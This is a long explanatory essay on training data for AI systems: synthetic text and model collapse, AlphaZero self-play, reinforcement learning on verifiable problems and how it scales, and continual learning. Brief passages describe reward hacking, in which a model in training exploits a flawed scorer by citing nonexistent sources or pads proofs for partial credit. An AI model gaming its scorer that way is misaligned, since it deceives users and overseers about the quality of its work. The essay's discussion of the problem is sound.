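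In DatologyAI's experiments, synthetic text helped models of different sizes by similar amounts. It raised scores by 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters, 7.3 at 3 billion and 7.1 at 8 billion, though the smallest model trained on more tokens than the others. The 3-billion model also beat an 8-billion model that trained on the same number of tokens with an older synthetic dataset. Better synthetic text can therefore make a small model more competitive, even if it helps large models just as much.

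Tramel argues that mixture-of-experts models especially need synthetic text. Each expert processes only part of the training data, and in practitioners' experience repeated data harms these models more than others, starting after about two epochs. He cites studies in which the amount of data these models need grows with their total parameters rather than their active ones. If so, a developer who adds experts saves compute but still needs more text.

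### Open models trained on synthetic text

Microsoft's Phi-4, an open-weight model from 2024 with 14 billion parameters, trained on about 40% synthetic text, according to Tramel. NVIDIA's public Nemotron-CC dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. Moonshot rephrased training text for Kimi K2 and found that ten different rewrites, each used once, worked at least as well as one rewrite used ten times. Arcee AI's AFM-4.5B trained on 7 trillion tokens that DatologyAI had curated, partly with its BeyondWeb method.

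Tramel estimates that trillions of the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training set are synthetic. Comparing the full 36 trillion with the number of words a child hears therefore overstates how much human writing the model needed.

Producing so much text is practical because the model that writes it can be small. Maini and colleagues used about 25,000 GPU-hours to rewrite 85 billion tokens, four times as many as they needed to train one of their 1.3-billion-parameter networks. For the 8-billion-parameter BeyondWeb model, Tramel estimates that writing the text took a third as much compute as training on it. Even counting that compute, the model needed 17% as much as the web-text model it was compared with.

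### Model collapse

Training on model-written text has a well-known danger, which Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse. They reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when each model trains on the previous model's output, rare material disappears and the output becomes less and less varied.

Text written by models can lose variety even if no model writes anything false. Suppose 1,000 human documents each contain a different fact. A model learns them and writes 1,000 documents, each repeating a fact chosen at random from its training set. The next model trains only on those documents and does the same. Each fact has a (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 chance, or about 37%, of being left out of the first batch, and once it is gone no later model can recover it.

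| Generation | Different facts left, on average |
|---|---|
| Human documents | 1,000 |
| 1 | 632 |
| 2 | 469 |
| 3 | 374 |
| 5 | 268 |
| 10 | 158 |

Suppose each new batch is added to the old documents instead of replacing them. All 1,000 facts stay in the collection. Their shares still drift at random, but each batch makes up a smaller part of the total than the one before. The first round adds 1/4 as much variance as one round of replacement, the second 1/9, the third 1/16, and so on. The total stays below 0.65 times the variance from one round of replacement, however many rounds follow.

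In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in reply to Shumailov's group that collapse is avoidable if synthetic data accumulate alongside human data. Most of the pretraining experiments described above keep human text in the mixture. Yang, Band and colleagues replaced the books with synthetic text but mixed in some ordinary web text. In one test of joined rewrites, Kim and colleagues attributed 70% of the improvement to mixing in the original pages.

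Dohmatob and colleagues answered that keeping human text in the training data may not be enough to prevent collapse. According to Kang and colleagues, Dohmatob's team found that even 1% synthetic data could cause a form of collapse in a small GPT-2 model trained on simple stories. The team expects larger models to reduce the problem but not remove it.

A consistent bias in synthetic text can cause an error that more data won't remove. Suppose people use a certain word 2% of the time in some context and a model uses it 1% of the time. A network that trains on 10% synthetic text and can't tell the two sources apart will settle on 1.9%, however much text it gets. That error hardly matters at first, but it sets a lower limit on the loss. A network that can recognize synthetic text from its style could learn the two frequencies separately.

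Kang and colleagues' experiments partly support both sides. Rephrased text caused no decline at the scales they tested, and their fitted curves predicted a lower minimum loss for every mixture containing synthetic text than for web text alone. Textbook-style text did cause the kind of harm that collapse theories predict. A model whose training data was one third textbooks overtook a model trained on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a model with two thirds textbooks stayed behind. A rewrite keeps the variety of its source page, while a textbook generated from a topic depends much more on the model's own tendencies.

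These experiments cover only one round of synthetic training, so they can't show whether small errors build up over several rounds. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' smaller run, automated checks found factual errors in 15% of the synthetic documents, compared with 2% of the human ones. The rate for synthetic documents fell to 9% in the larger run. The new models still improved, but if models like them wrote the next training set, their mistakes could become part of the source material.

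## Self-play and reinforcement learning as sources of data

When a model writes text for other models to train on, its mistakes usually go into the text because nothing checks for them. Board games avoid this problem, since the rules determine who has won. A program can play against itself any number of times and learn from the results without any human games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi this way in 2017 and became stronger than any human player.

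### How AlphaZero makes its own training data

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the game's result. Before choosing a move, the program follows possible continuations hundreds of times, favouring moves the network gives a high probability and returning more often to those that lead to promising positions.

Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 10%, but the opponent's replies prove weak, and 180 of 300 search steps go through that move. The search has in effect raised the move's probability to 60%. After the game, the position becomes a training example whose targets are each move's share of the search steps and the game's result. Training shifts the network's first guess towards those shares, so the next search starts from a better guess.

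In self-play, a network plays against itself, so its games get harder as it improves. A program that plays better than people do would eventually have little to learn from a fixed collection of human games.

### The best network size when data are unlimited

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They then had the agents play one another and gave each a strength, γ, such that agent 1's expected score against agent 2 is

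γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂)

With plenty of compute, strength grew with the number of parameters as N^0.88 in Connect Four. A network twice as large was therefore about 1.84 times as strong and could expect to score 65% against the smaller one. When compute was limited and each budget went to the best size for it, strength grew as C^0.55. Setting the two equal gives the best size for a budget:

N^0.88 ∝ C^0.55, so N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62

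Pentago gave almost the same exponent, 0.63.

Data were unlimited in these experiments, but generating them took nearly all the compute. The networks ran about 2,000 times to generate games for each time they ran to learn from one. With a fixed number of search steps per move, the compute needed to generate a position is proportional to the size of the network, so the number of positions can grow only as C^0.38. With ten times the compute, the best network is 4.2 times as large and trains on 2.4 times as many positions. For language models, equal growth would make both size and data about 3.2 times as large. Self-play removes the limit set by a finite stock of data, but a developer still has to divide compute between size and data. In these two games, the best division favours size somewhat more than it does for text.

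Neumann and Gros point out that tuning AlphaZero's settings could change their exponents, just as Hoffmann and colleagues had to correct those of Kaplan and colleagues.

If their trend also held for harder games, DeepMind's own networks were up to a hundred times too small for the compute spent on them. DeepMind's training curves end in long, nearly flat stretches, as expected if the networks were trained for too long. But the trend may not apply to chess and Go, which are much larger games and for which DeepMind used a different kind of network. Small networks also have an advantage when time is short. In Connect Four matches with a fixed amount of computation per move, strength stopped rising steadily among the largest networks because they could complete fewer search steps.

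Larger networks were also more data-efficient, always playing better than smaller ones after training on the same number of positions. This efficiency hardly matters in Connect Four, but it would matter for a robot, which has to collect its experience by moving around in the real world.

Improvement in Connect Four stopped when the agents came close to perfect play, so the difficulty of the game limited the useful size of the network. Neumann and Gros (2024) report in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that in checkers and the African board game Oware, agents got stronger with network size up to a point and then got weaker. These agents hadn't reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with different settings became stronger still.

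Neumann and Gros link this to how often each position comes up. In Connect Four, games diverge, so any given late position is rare. In Oware and checkers, many games end in the same few positions, which makes some late positions among the most common in the training data. Larger networks predicted the results of these endings better but did worse on early positions, which matter more. The explanation is tentative, since it comes from a correlation in two games. But the result is an example of a network too large for its training, and a shortage of data can't be the cause.

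### Problems with answers a computer can check

Language models can learn from their own attempts in a similar way when a computer can check the result. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof line by line, and tests can show whether a program works. In a common method, the model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, each success scores 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. If all eight pass or all eight fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

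The problems therefore have to suit the model's current ability, and people usually write or collect them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own problems. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out one of these three parts from the others, by predicting the output, finding an input that would produce a given output, or writing a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

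The model earns a reward for proposing as well as for solving. The reward for a proposal is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, except that a problem no attempt solves earns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and there are n attempts, the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

With eight attempts, this is highest at p = 26%, so the model does best by proposing problems it can solve about a quarter of the time. The preschoolers in Schulz and Bonawitz's experiment made a comparable choice when they kept playing with the box whose levers they didn't yet understand.

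Starting from ordinary pretrained models, this method scored an average of 1.8 percentage points higher on coding and mathematics than earlier methods that had used tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Larger coding models improved more, with gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since the models had already learned to read and write code from a great deal of human text. Some of the improvement was probably easy to get, because a base model has had little practice at finishing a chain of reasoning and presenting an answer, and can gain a lot just by learning to do that.

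There are reasons to expect the loop to stall, though in principle it could run forever. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has less than a 0.1% chance of solving it in eight tries, so it almost never earns a reward. The model can also meet the 26% target with tedious problems, such as long sums in which it keeps making slips. Zhao and colleagues tell the model to make each problem different from earlier ones, but a different problem isn't always more useful. AlphaZero has less trouble with this because its opponent wins by finding real weaknesses.

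Reinforcement learning may teach a model something new or only make it more reliable. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises its success rate on the first attempt to 63% would make it far more useful, but somebody with enough computing power and a way to check answers could already have got the same answers by making 100 attempts with the original model. The distinction becomes less clear when training goes on for long enough, because a model that has mastered one kind of problem may start to succeed occasionally at harder ones and can then learn from those successes.

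### How the gains change with compute and size

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues describe the improvement with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is the share it solved before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling R approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Curves fitted to the early part of a run predicted the rest well, even in a run that took 100,000 GPU-hours.

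Different training methods had different ceilings, so a method that is ahead early can end up behind. Suppose two methods both start at 20%, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway from 20% to that ceiling after one unit of compute. The second has a ceiling of 70% but needs four units to get halfway. After one unit, the first method leads by 40% to 30%, and the second overtakes it only after 11 units.

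Many common adjustments, including putting the problems in a particular order, mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists the training data and the quality of the checker among the things that can raise the ceiling. If so, developers still need good data for reinforcement learning, but it consists of problems and ways to check the answers instead of pages of text.

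There is less evidence on how the ceiling depends on the size of the model. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Their formula for error is

log L = E(N) − k(N) × log C

where L is the model's error on test problems and k is how fast the error falls with compute. Larger models had a higher k, but the advantage levelled off. At equal compute, the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first, because a smaller model gets through more training steps. This formula has no ceiling, so it can show that larger models improve faster but not where they end up. The larger gains of the larger models in *Absolute Zero* suggest that they also end up higher, though there too the runs don't establish a ceiling for any size.

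Toby Ord thinks scaling up reinforcement learning will soon become too expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses results from OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times as much computation at answer time typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Part of the reason may be that attempts get longer as training proceeds. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps.

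Ord adds that developers could make such large increases only because they started from so little. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, similarly suggests that the faster progress may have been a one-time effect that would end once reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining.

### One bit per attempt

A more basic objection is that rewards carry very little information. If an attempt can only pass or fail, the result gives at most one bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. In general it gives

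−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

where p is the chance of success. This comes to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. An attempt may run to 10,000 tokens. The same amount of human text, at about 4 bits per token, contains 40,000 bits, and the model gets a correction at every token. By this count, text carries 40,000 times as much information per token as a pass-or-fail reward at its best, and about 500,000 times as much when only 1% of attempts succeed.

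A reward also doesn't indicate which part of an attempt was good. A proof may fail because of one false step in a hundred, yet training makes the other 99 steps less likely too. The effects on harmless steps cancel out only over many attempts.

But a trained model can learn much less than those 40,000 bits from text, because most of them are unpredictable even for a perfect predictor. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was about 0.16 nats per token above a perfect predictor's, which is 0.23 bits per token, or 2,300 bits in 10,000 tokens. Text is still far ahead, but by a factor of a few thousand rather than 40,000.

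Bits from rewards are also often more useful than bits from web text. Much of what a model could still learn from web text is of no use to most people, such as the opening hours of a shop that has since closed, while a reward concerns what the developer wants. A pretrained model may also need only a little guidance. If it already has 1,000 ways of approaching a problem, picking the best one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A model with random parameters would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would get almost no information from rewards. Developers therefore pretrain on text first, and reinforcement learning on language models reduces the need for more human text without making the original text unnecessary.

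Denser rewards would also help. Ten separate tests of a program can give up to ten bits instead of one, and a checker that marks each line of a proof can show where the proof went wrong. In AlphaZero, the result of a game (win, draw or loss) gives at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, but the search provides much more information by supplying a target for every move in every position. A game of Connect Four lasts about 25 moves. However, a model can learn to collect partial credit without solving the problem, for instance by writing many correct but irrelevant lines of proof.

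### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's models show how much can change after pretraining. GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model, and o1 and o3 are reasoning models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's response to OpenAI, gives these figures for their pretraining loss and their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
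| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The base model behind o3 gave the correct token only about 0.2% more probability than GPT-4o's did, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI tried to go further with pretraining in GPT-4.5, using about ten times as much compute as before, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o.

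So a model can improve a great deal without predicting text any better. But reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports a tenfold increase in both training compute and the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, so some of o3's lead comes from longer thinking. OpenAI may also have used new human text. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes the training as some mixture of reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems and fine-tuning on high-quality data, some of which may have come from human experts. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes reinforcement learning as probably the main source of improvement.

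Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026) looked for the same effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss when predicting text written after its training data ended, then estimated each model's capability score from that loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% interval, 35% to 75%). The result was much the same whether Ivanov tested the models on code, web pages or other text.

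That is the best available estimate of how much progress doesn't depend on predicting text better. But it covers everything after pretraining, including longer reasoning and training on answers written by stronger models. It may also not apply to the leading companies' own models. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, so its newest models combine better pretraining with any gains from reinforcement learning. Still, the gains at fixed loss fit a steady trend up to mid-2026, which is some evidence that they weren't a brief effect of catching up.

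### Where there is no reliable check

Many tasks, such as writing an essay or a business plan, have no equivalent of a proof checker. Developers can train a second model to score the answers, but Zhao and colleagues avoided this because a model in training may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

Small flaws in a scorer can have large effects in reinforcement learning, because the model learns to produce more of whatever passes. Suppose an honest answer passes half the time, and one answer in 1,000 uses a trick that always passes, such as citing an impressive source that doesn't exist. If each round of training imitates the answers that passed, the odds that an answer uses the trick double every round, and after ten rounds about half the answers use it. This exaggerates the speed, since honest answers would improve as well. If a developer uses a flawed scorer only to filter text, by contrast,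 it lets through a fixed share of errors.

Other tasks have reliable but slow checks. A chemist can test whether a new compound works, but the experiment may take weeks, and more compute won't shorten it. Experience is then limited again, much as it is for a young animal, and a network that learns more from each attempt would be worth paying for.

Practice on tasks whose answers can be checked reliably would matter more if the skills carried over to other tasks, and some do. In *Absolute Zero*, two models with 7 billion parameters practised only on programming puzzles they had made up, yet their average scores in mathematics rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Other coding models gained only 0.65 points in mathematics from reinforcement learning. But mathematics is close to programming, and both have answers that are clearly right or wrong, so these gains don't show that the skills carry over to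 tasks without such answers.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on the fourth, which is based on a test called WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on such conditions in their reinforcement learning. If that is why progress didn't speed up on this test, skills learned through reinforcement learning may transfer poorly even from one kind of programming to another.

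## Learning from ongoing experience after training

Reinforcement learning, like pretraining, normally ends before the public can use a model. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that developers freeze a language model's parameters before release. Correcting the same mistake every day for a year would therefore not change the parameters.

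A fixed dataset limits what even an infinitely large network can learn, because adding parameters doesn't reduce the data term in the Chinchilla formula. A model that kept learning while in use would keep adding data, which would lower that term and increase the network's useful size.

More text of the same kind would help a leading model very little. In the corrected formula, the data term for 36 trillion tokens is about 0.023, and adding 36 trillion new tokens a year for ten years would lower it only to 0.009. The case for continued learning therefore rests mostly on experience that existing text doesn't contain, such as how one company's software works or the result of an experiment nobody has run.

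David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that models should learn from data produced by their own actions, so that the data gets harder as the model gets better. They say that human text can't contain discoveries people haven't made yet, and that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the text that could still improve a strong model. They also think any fixed method of producing synthetic data will fall behind as the model improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

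In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI agents should learn from one long stream of experience, as animals do, instead of starting afresh with each conversation. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and activity for months and learn from changes in their resting heart rate. Rewards based on heart rate can reinforce good advice that a human rater, judging it before anyone had tried it, would have underestimated.

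Silver and Sutton's April 2025 claim that progress from human data was slowing has held up poorly, since OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen faster than before. AlphaProof is also a favourable example, because a proof checker is fast and never wrong, while a resting heart rate takes weeks to change and does so for many reasons. But their main point doesn't depend on human text having run out, because a model can't learn from a dataset what happened after the data was collected.

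### A world bigger than any network

Sutton and Khurram Javed give a more general reason to keep learning, which they call the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, as the Alberta AI institute Amii (2023) wrote when announcing a talk by Javed. Such an agent can't store the best response to every situation, so it does better to keep adjusting to the one it is in.

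Suppose a program has one parameter, its guess at today's temperature, in a town that ranges from 0°C in winter to 20°C in summer. The best fixed guess is 10°C, which is off by 10 degrees at both extremes. If the program adjusts its guess a little every day, it stays close all year. A program with twelve parameters, one for each month, could stop learning and still do fairly well until the climate changed. Size and continued learning are partly substitutes here, but in a big enough world no program has enough parameters to do well without continuing to learn.

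In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) express this idea mathematically. Their agent is part of its environment, like a pattern of cells on an infinite grid, so it is smaller than the environment however large it is. They measure how much continued learning improves the agent's predictions of its own future, and show that the agent's capacity limits this improvement. By this measure, an agent that stops learning is never the best possible, but that follows partly from the measure itself, which rewards only the benefits of continued learning.

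Experience must arrive fast enough for a larger network to always find more to learn, a condition the hypothesis seems to leave out. Suppose an agent processes 100,000 tokens a day and each lesson stays relevant for 1,000 days. However big the world is, the agent never has more than 100 million relevant tokens to learn from. The 20-to-1 rule gives 5 million parameters for that much data, and even Kim and colleagues' heavily regularized networks, at seven parameters per token, would have only 700 million. One agent's experience provides far too little data to justify a very large network, unless the network also learns from other data or from other agents' experience.

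Some tasks also have only a limited amount to learn, as Connect Four did for AlphaZero. Sutton and Javed aren't asking for unlimited size either. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about their new company, Oak Lab, they say they are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. Kimi K2 already has that many parameters.

### Catastrophic forgetting

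The first obstacle is that a network trained on something new tends to lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same parameters serve many purposes. For example, a network might have two parameters, a and b, and output a times the first input plus b times the second. It has learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1, with a = 1 and b = 1. It is then trained to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because b has no effect on the new example. When both inputs are 1, the network now outputs 4 instead of 2.

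This network is large enough to get both examples right, with a = 3 and b = −1. But training on the new example alone doesn't move b towards −1. Training on both examples together would have found that solution. Developers do this when they replay old data alongside new, but they have to keep the old data and use compute to train on it again.

Extra size can reduce forgetting. In a simple network like this, learning one example disturbs the answer to another in proportion to how much their inputs overlap. Two random inputs of 100 numbers typically overlap by about 10%, and two of 10,000 numbers by about 1%. But real tasks aren't random. Two programming languages have a lot in common, so a network that learns one and then the other will use many of the same parameters for both, however large it is.

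Researchers have known since 1989 that neural networks can lose old abilities as they learn new ones. That year, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other digits and saw it lose that ability as it learned to add 2. Modern language models forget too. When Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a small language model new facts, its score on questions it could previously answer fell by 89% after ordinary training. A common method that trains only a small set of added parameters limited the fall to 71%.

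### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning new things, even when forgetting old ones is acceptable. Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity. They trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The tasks were equally hard on average, so falling scores would mean that the networks were learning less well. Well-tuned networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

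In another test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk. Its performance rose for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. By 20 million time steps it failed every time, although its surroundings had not changed.

In these networks, the parameters kept growing in magnitude, and many units (artificial neurons) became almost permanently inactive or began to duplicate one another. An inactive unit passes on no signal, so it is hard to retrain for a new use. The network then works like one with fewer parameters.

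Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces the least useful units. At each step it scores every unit by how strong its output is and how much the next layer depends on it. Occasionally it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random input connections and sets its output connections to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first. It then protects the new unit for a while, since those zero connections would otherwise make it the next one replaced. In one experiment, the method replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates. Networks trained this way kept learning for as long as the researchers tested them. Weight decay alone also prevented much of the damage.

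According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton says the ideas behind this algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but the 2024 experiments don't establish that. In the experiment that added new image classes over time, the researchers kept training on the old classes so that forgetting would not affect the result.

For language models, the best evidence comes from Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained networks of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each round they took a copy of the network and measured how quickly it learned Vietnamese. At first, most networks learned it faster after each round, because knowing more languages helped. Eventually every network began to learn it more slowly, and the larger ones held out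 longer. The turning point came after T blocks of 5 billion tokens, where

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

and P is the number of parameters, leaving out embeddings. The table applies this law, with its unrounded exponent of 0.8269. Only the first two sizes are in the range they tested.

| Parameters | Tokens before learning slows | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.02 trillion | 4,500 |
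| 314 million | 0.7 trillion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |
| 70 billion | 60 trillion | 860 |
| 1 trillion | 540 trillion | 540 |

A network that has to keep learning has a reason to be large besides fitting its present data better. Doubling its size lets it process about 1.8 times as much text before learning slows. By this law, Llama 3 8B would have passed that point during its 15 trillion tokens of training, while Llama 3 70B would have processed less than half the text it could handle before learning slowed.

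The law is rough, and two of the eight networks fit it poorly. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite an independent study in which billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, close to the law's prediction. The slowdown was also fairly small, much smaller than the collapse of the walking robot. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the usual weight decay of 0.1, and they cite other work in which stronger weight decay preserved plasticity but raised the pretraining loss.

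### Notes and long context

The simplest way to avoid both obstacles is to leave the parameters unchanged. An agent can keep its whole history in its context (the text it reads before each answer), or write notes and look them up later. Silver and Sutton count this as learning from experience too.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes memory and skill workflows in agents from two leading companies, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. In these workflows, the agent decides what to keep and reuse within rules that the developer has set. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also automatically shorten their history when it gets too long.

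*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) measured how much such methods help. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading table names, and scores more if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true. The researchers compared each agent with a copy that started every question with no memory. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, closed 25.4% of the gap between its score without memory and the highest possible score.

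Purpose-built memory systems did no better. With the same model, a notepad achieved 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, a system that automatically stores and retrieves memories achieved 20.2%, compared with 20.1% for plain history. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even when the feedback contradicted them.

Larger models didn't appear to learn more from their history either, though companies don't publish these models' sizes. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sells as more capable than Sonnet, gained 19.5%, which is within the margin of error of Sonnet's gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, less than the 16.4% of the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. These results don't support the idea that learning from notes makes a bigger network more worthwhile.

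Experience may mostly save agents time. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through, agents that remembered earlier problems led those that didn't by 24.0 points on a 100-point scale, but at the deadline they led by only 1.2. The researchers ran each version only once for most comparisons, so the final difference could easily be chance.

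*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on ladders of five work assignments, or levels, with later levels building on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the ladders. These scores reflect both learning and general ability, because a stronger model would pass more levels even if it remembered nothing from earlier ones.

### Changing the parameters during use

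Other researchers do change the parameters after training. The most direct method is to train the network on the text it is processing. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a model that attends only to recent text and stores earlier text by updating some of its parameters. At 3 billion parameters, it used long texts about as well as a model that attends to the whole text, and it was 2.7 times as fast on texts of 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text, as one would expect when the parameters hold only a summary of the earlier text. The updates also last only for the current text, so the method is more a substitute for a long context than for lasting memory.

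A model can also write its own training material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage, write notes on what followed from it, and train on those notes. They rewarded the model for notes that improved its later answers. The model then answered 47.0% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. When it learned many passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

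Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) reduced forgetting with a different kind of self-teaching. A model with a worked example in its context acts as the teacher, and the same model without the example learns to match the teacher's output. Because the targets stay close to what the model would have written, training changes less of what it learned before.

Layered memories let some parts of a network change while others keep older knowledge. Lin and colleagues gave their model a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which it uses for each token, and updated only the slots that were unusually active on the new facts. The model learned as many facts as with ordinary training, but its score on the old questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed "nested learning" in 2025, in which some groups of parameters change often and others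 rarely, so that recent experience doesn't immediately overwrite older knowledge. They reported better predictions than those of ordinary networks of the same size, but their models had only about a billion parameters.

Sparse memory is the most interesting of these for useful size. If new facts go into slots that old facts don't use, a network that keeps learning will eventually need more slots. Its useful size would grow with its experience, while the compute per token stayed nearly the same, as it does when a developer adds experts.

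### One child or a million copies

A child's experience changes the synapses of one brain, and nobody can copy those changes into another. People pass on what they know by talking and showing, which is slow. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second, an hour of conversation conveys about 4.5 kilobytes. The parameters of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, and a developer can copy all of them exactly.

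Many copies of a model can also gather experience at once. If a million copies each process 100,000 tokens a day, together they process 36.5 trillion a year, about as many as Alibaba used to train Qwen3. This could supply experience much faster than a single agent can gather it. But much of it would be nearly the same, since many people ask the same questions. Some work also takes years to show results, and running more copies doesn't shorten that wait.

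The copies can pool their experience in three ways. They can share notes, which requires no training but leaves the parameters unchanged. They can send their records to the developer, who trains the next version on them. Or each copy can train separately and send back only the changes to its parameters, which keeps the records private.

Combining separately trained copies of a network by averaging their weights works best if the copies start out identical and stay similar. Suppose a network's output is a × b × the input. It behaves the same with a = 2 and b = 3 as with a = −2 and b = −3, but averaging those two settings makes both weights zero, so the output is always zero.

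Any form of pooling also needs users' permission and a way to tell good lessons from bad ones. A false lesson in the shared parameters would reach every copy of the model, not just a few friends, as a child's might.

Pooling experience from many users works for narrow tasks with quick feedback. Cursor's coding tool suggests a programmer's next edit, and in 2025 the company described training the underlying model on whether people accept its suggestions. The tool handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor released new versions several times a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Google has also trained its phone keyboard to predict words by combining model changes that individual phones compute and send back.

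There is much less evidence from harder work, such as research. Qin and colleagues cite a 2026 system by Gao and colleagues in which teams of agents share the state of their experiments, but only within one project. Nobody has publicly shown a general model that gets steadily better because its copies share what they learn across many kinds of work.

### Whether retraining is enough

A sceptic can reply that models don't need to learn continually, because developers can store recent experience in the context and retrain every few months. Cursor's method is a kind of frequent retraining. Training from scratch on old and new data together avoids forgetting and loss of plasticity, and Dohare and colleagues describe it as the most common way to add a lot of new data.

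A model's context can hold its experience between versions if the gap is short. Patel's estimate implies that a person takes in about 30,000 tokens of language a day, so a million-token context would hold about a month of it. An agent that reads code all day would fill the context much sooner, and would then have to discard or summarize some of what it had read.

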